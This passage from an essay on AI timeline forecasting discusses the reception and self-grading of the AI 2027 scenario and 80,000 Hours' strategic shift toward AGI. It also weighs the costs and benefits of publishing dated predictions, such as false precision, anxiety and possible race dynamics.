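The scenario quickly reached people outside the field. The New York Times covered it when it came out and quoted Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought the forecast was not based on scientific evidence. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. Asked whether the United States might have to pause AI development, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause.

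That is impressive for a forecast, but there is no sign that the forecast changed any policy. Vance could easily have given the same answer about China without reading it.

### How its authors graded it

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's first year with what had happened. These are some of the results:

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
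|---|---|---|
| Best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace, and most of the others were on schedule. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. (As mentioned earlier, they put the pace somewhat higher by August.)

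The authors reached 65% by averaging by category, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A simple average of the predictions gives 75%. The authors also gave a very low mark to the prediction about how much AI speeds up AI research. One of them explained in a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had changed their minds about the size of the effect, rather than how fast it was growing.

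The miss on the coding test may also be weaker evidence than it looks. Eleven days after the grading, OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined, or about 82 of the 500 in the full set, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. A system that solved every problem correctly could therefore have scored below the predicted 85%.

Some of the most important parts of the AI 2027 scenario can't be graded yet. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can check a claim that a model is aligned until something goes seriously wrong. Still, few forecasters publish enough detail to be graded this closely. The authors also reported that their own timelines had lengthened during 2025.

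### 80,000 Hours changes its strategy

80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) describes the clearest recent change of plan. The organisation had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but had kept producing advice on many other subjects. In 2025 it decided to put its active effort into AGI, mainly because AGI could plausibly arrive much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years before. It also wanted to act before laws and norms about AI were settled.

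80,000 Hours said it would do little or no research into careers outside AI, and acknowledged that other areas would be more neglected as a result. It would keep its older articles available and still list non-AI jobs on its job board, though with a higher bar. It suggested that someone else might start an organisation to advise on careers in biosecurity or nuclear security. According to *80,000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, about 80% of the organisation's new content would be about AGI, and the author knew of no public consultation before the change of focus.

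The original announcement said that companies might plausibly develop AGI "by 2030". After January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed this to "within the next decade". It explained in a note that it now thinks AGI is more likely to come between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, and that it gives neither period more than a 50% chance. It didn't announce a new strategy to go with the new date.

The history of 80,000 Hours provides evidence for both sides. A large change in its expectations over five years helped to change what it did, while a later, smaller change apparently altered only the wording. People who call most timeline updates irrelevant would predict roughly this pattern. But 80,000 Hours had also said that it would need strong reasons to change direction again, and that alone may explain why the second revision had little effect.

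A forum user called untanglerfish asked 80,000 Hours to commit publicly to returning to a broader focus if short timelines turned out to be wrong, for example if AI models failed to reach a named benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had already said it was planning to identify signs that its strategy was going wrong. A specific commitment would be more useful to people working on other causes, since they could hold the organization to it.

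### Costs with some evidence

People have changed plans in ways they later regretted or that others thought unwise. Ord, for example, believed it was too late to write another book. A campaigner for a pause on AI describes people who gave up projects that might have done the most good around 2029, then spent months looking for something faster and found something worse. These are real harms from misusing a timeline, but there are only a few such stories, and nobody has counted how often it happens. The time people spend on the debate itself is just as hard to count.

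There is clearer evidence of false precision. *AI 2027* included a graph of how quickly AI would become able to do longer coding tasks, and its authors later found an error in it. Real progress was well behind the faulty curve, at 0.66 times the predicted pace, but slightly ahead of the trajectory their model actually implied, at 1.04 times.

Critics of precise forecasts sensibly suggest that someone who can't say why they prefer a median 40 years away to one 50 years away should report the whole range. They can still rule out dates they have reasons to reject. Model builders can point to the faulty graph in reply, because an error in a private hunch would probably never have been found.

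Forecasts that named a year have also failed in public. *2025 in AI predictions* reviewed several after the year ended and judged Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 mostly false. Another forecaster had given a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and none did. That miss is only weak evidence of poor forecasting, since forecasts made at 60% should fail four times in ten. Nobody has shown that these failures made the public or governments trust more careful forecasters less.

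A little evidence suggests that the debate has also made some people anxious. Yudkowsky has said that thinking about timelines was bad for his mental health, and he worried that others would cope less well. Some people who work with newcomers find that talk of dates frightens them without helping them act. These accounts are believable, but they don't separate fear of the date from fear of what strong AI might do.

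Precise forecasts can also give later dates than rumors do. In 2017 a couple of leading AI safety researchers began arguing that AGI might be five years away, which badly frightened some people in the field. But when Ord and his colleagues drew probability curves for its arrival that year, only one of the eight had a median within ten years. Defenders of timeline models say the models still sometimes give later dates than people hear from AI companies or at parties in San Francisco.

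### Costs that people fear

Yudkowsky thought the title *AI 2027* sacrificed credibility for short-term attention, though he didn't tell its authors so before they published it. In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a critic imagined gloating at Christmas 2027, then realised that this would count only if he registered his own predictions first.

The project's members said they would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had objected in time. They had chosen it after an internal survey, and one now wishes they had called it "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Another commenter thought the year in the title would hardly matter. On this view, people will forgive the title if progress by the end of 2027 is so dramatic that nobody regards AI as a normal technology. If progress is less dramatic than that, calling the scenario *AI 2029* wouldn't have helped.

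Naming years can also earn a forecaster credibility. Kokotajlo was worth listening to in 2025 partly because much of *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he had published in 2021, had come true. Dates are also hard to avoid altogether. A commenter reminded Yudkowsky that in 2017 he had bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, although Yudkowsky had called the bet not very serious.

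A more serious fear is that early dates encourage a race, because companies or governments that believe strong AI is close and enormously valuable may hurry to build it first. One participant in the argument about Open Philanthropy recalled a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people who worked closely with the foundation. The hosts took short timelines seriously but demanded secrecy because they feared others would decide AI was worth getting into without also believing it was dangerous.

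If that memory is accurate, the fear kept some short timelines out of the public debate, even though nobody has shown that the danger was real. It may also have made people close to the foundation look more relaxed than they were. As a partial solution, one reader suggested publishing a cryptographic hash of a secret forecast, so that its author can later prove what they predicted.

It would be very hard to tell how much published dates have added to the race. AI companies already had strong commercial reasons to move quickly, and their leaders often had short timelines of their own. *AI 2027* describes a race with China as dangerous, which a reader could take either as a warning to slow down or as a reason to try to win.

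The same difficulty affects the main claim on the other side, that forecasts have persuaded outsiders to take strong AI seriously. Governments have shown signs of attention, including Vance's remark and a 2017 report by Oxford researchers with Finland's foreign ministry that mentioned a 50% chance of AGI before 2040. Even some people who want far less talk about timelines think *AI 2027* was useful for reaching the public. But Yudkowsky believes ChatGPT changed people's minds where years of argument had failed. Anyone who became interested in AI after 2022 could have been responding to the forecasts, the products or both, and nobody has found a way to tell how much each contributed.
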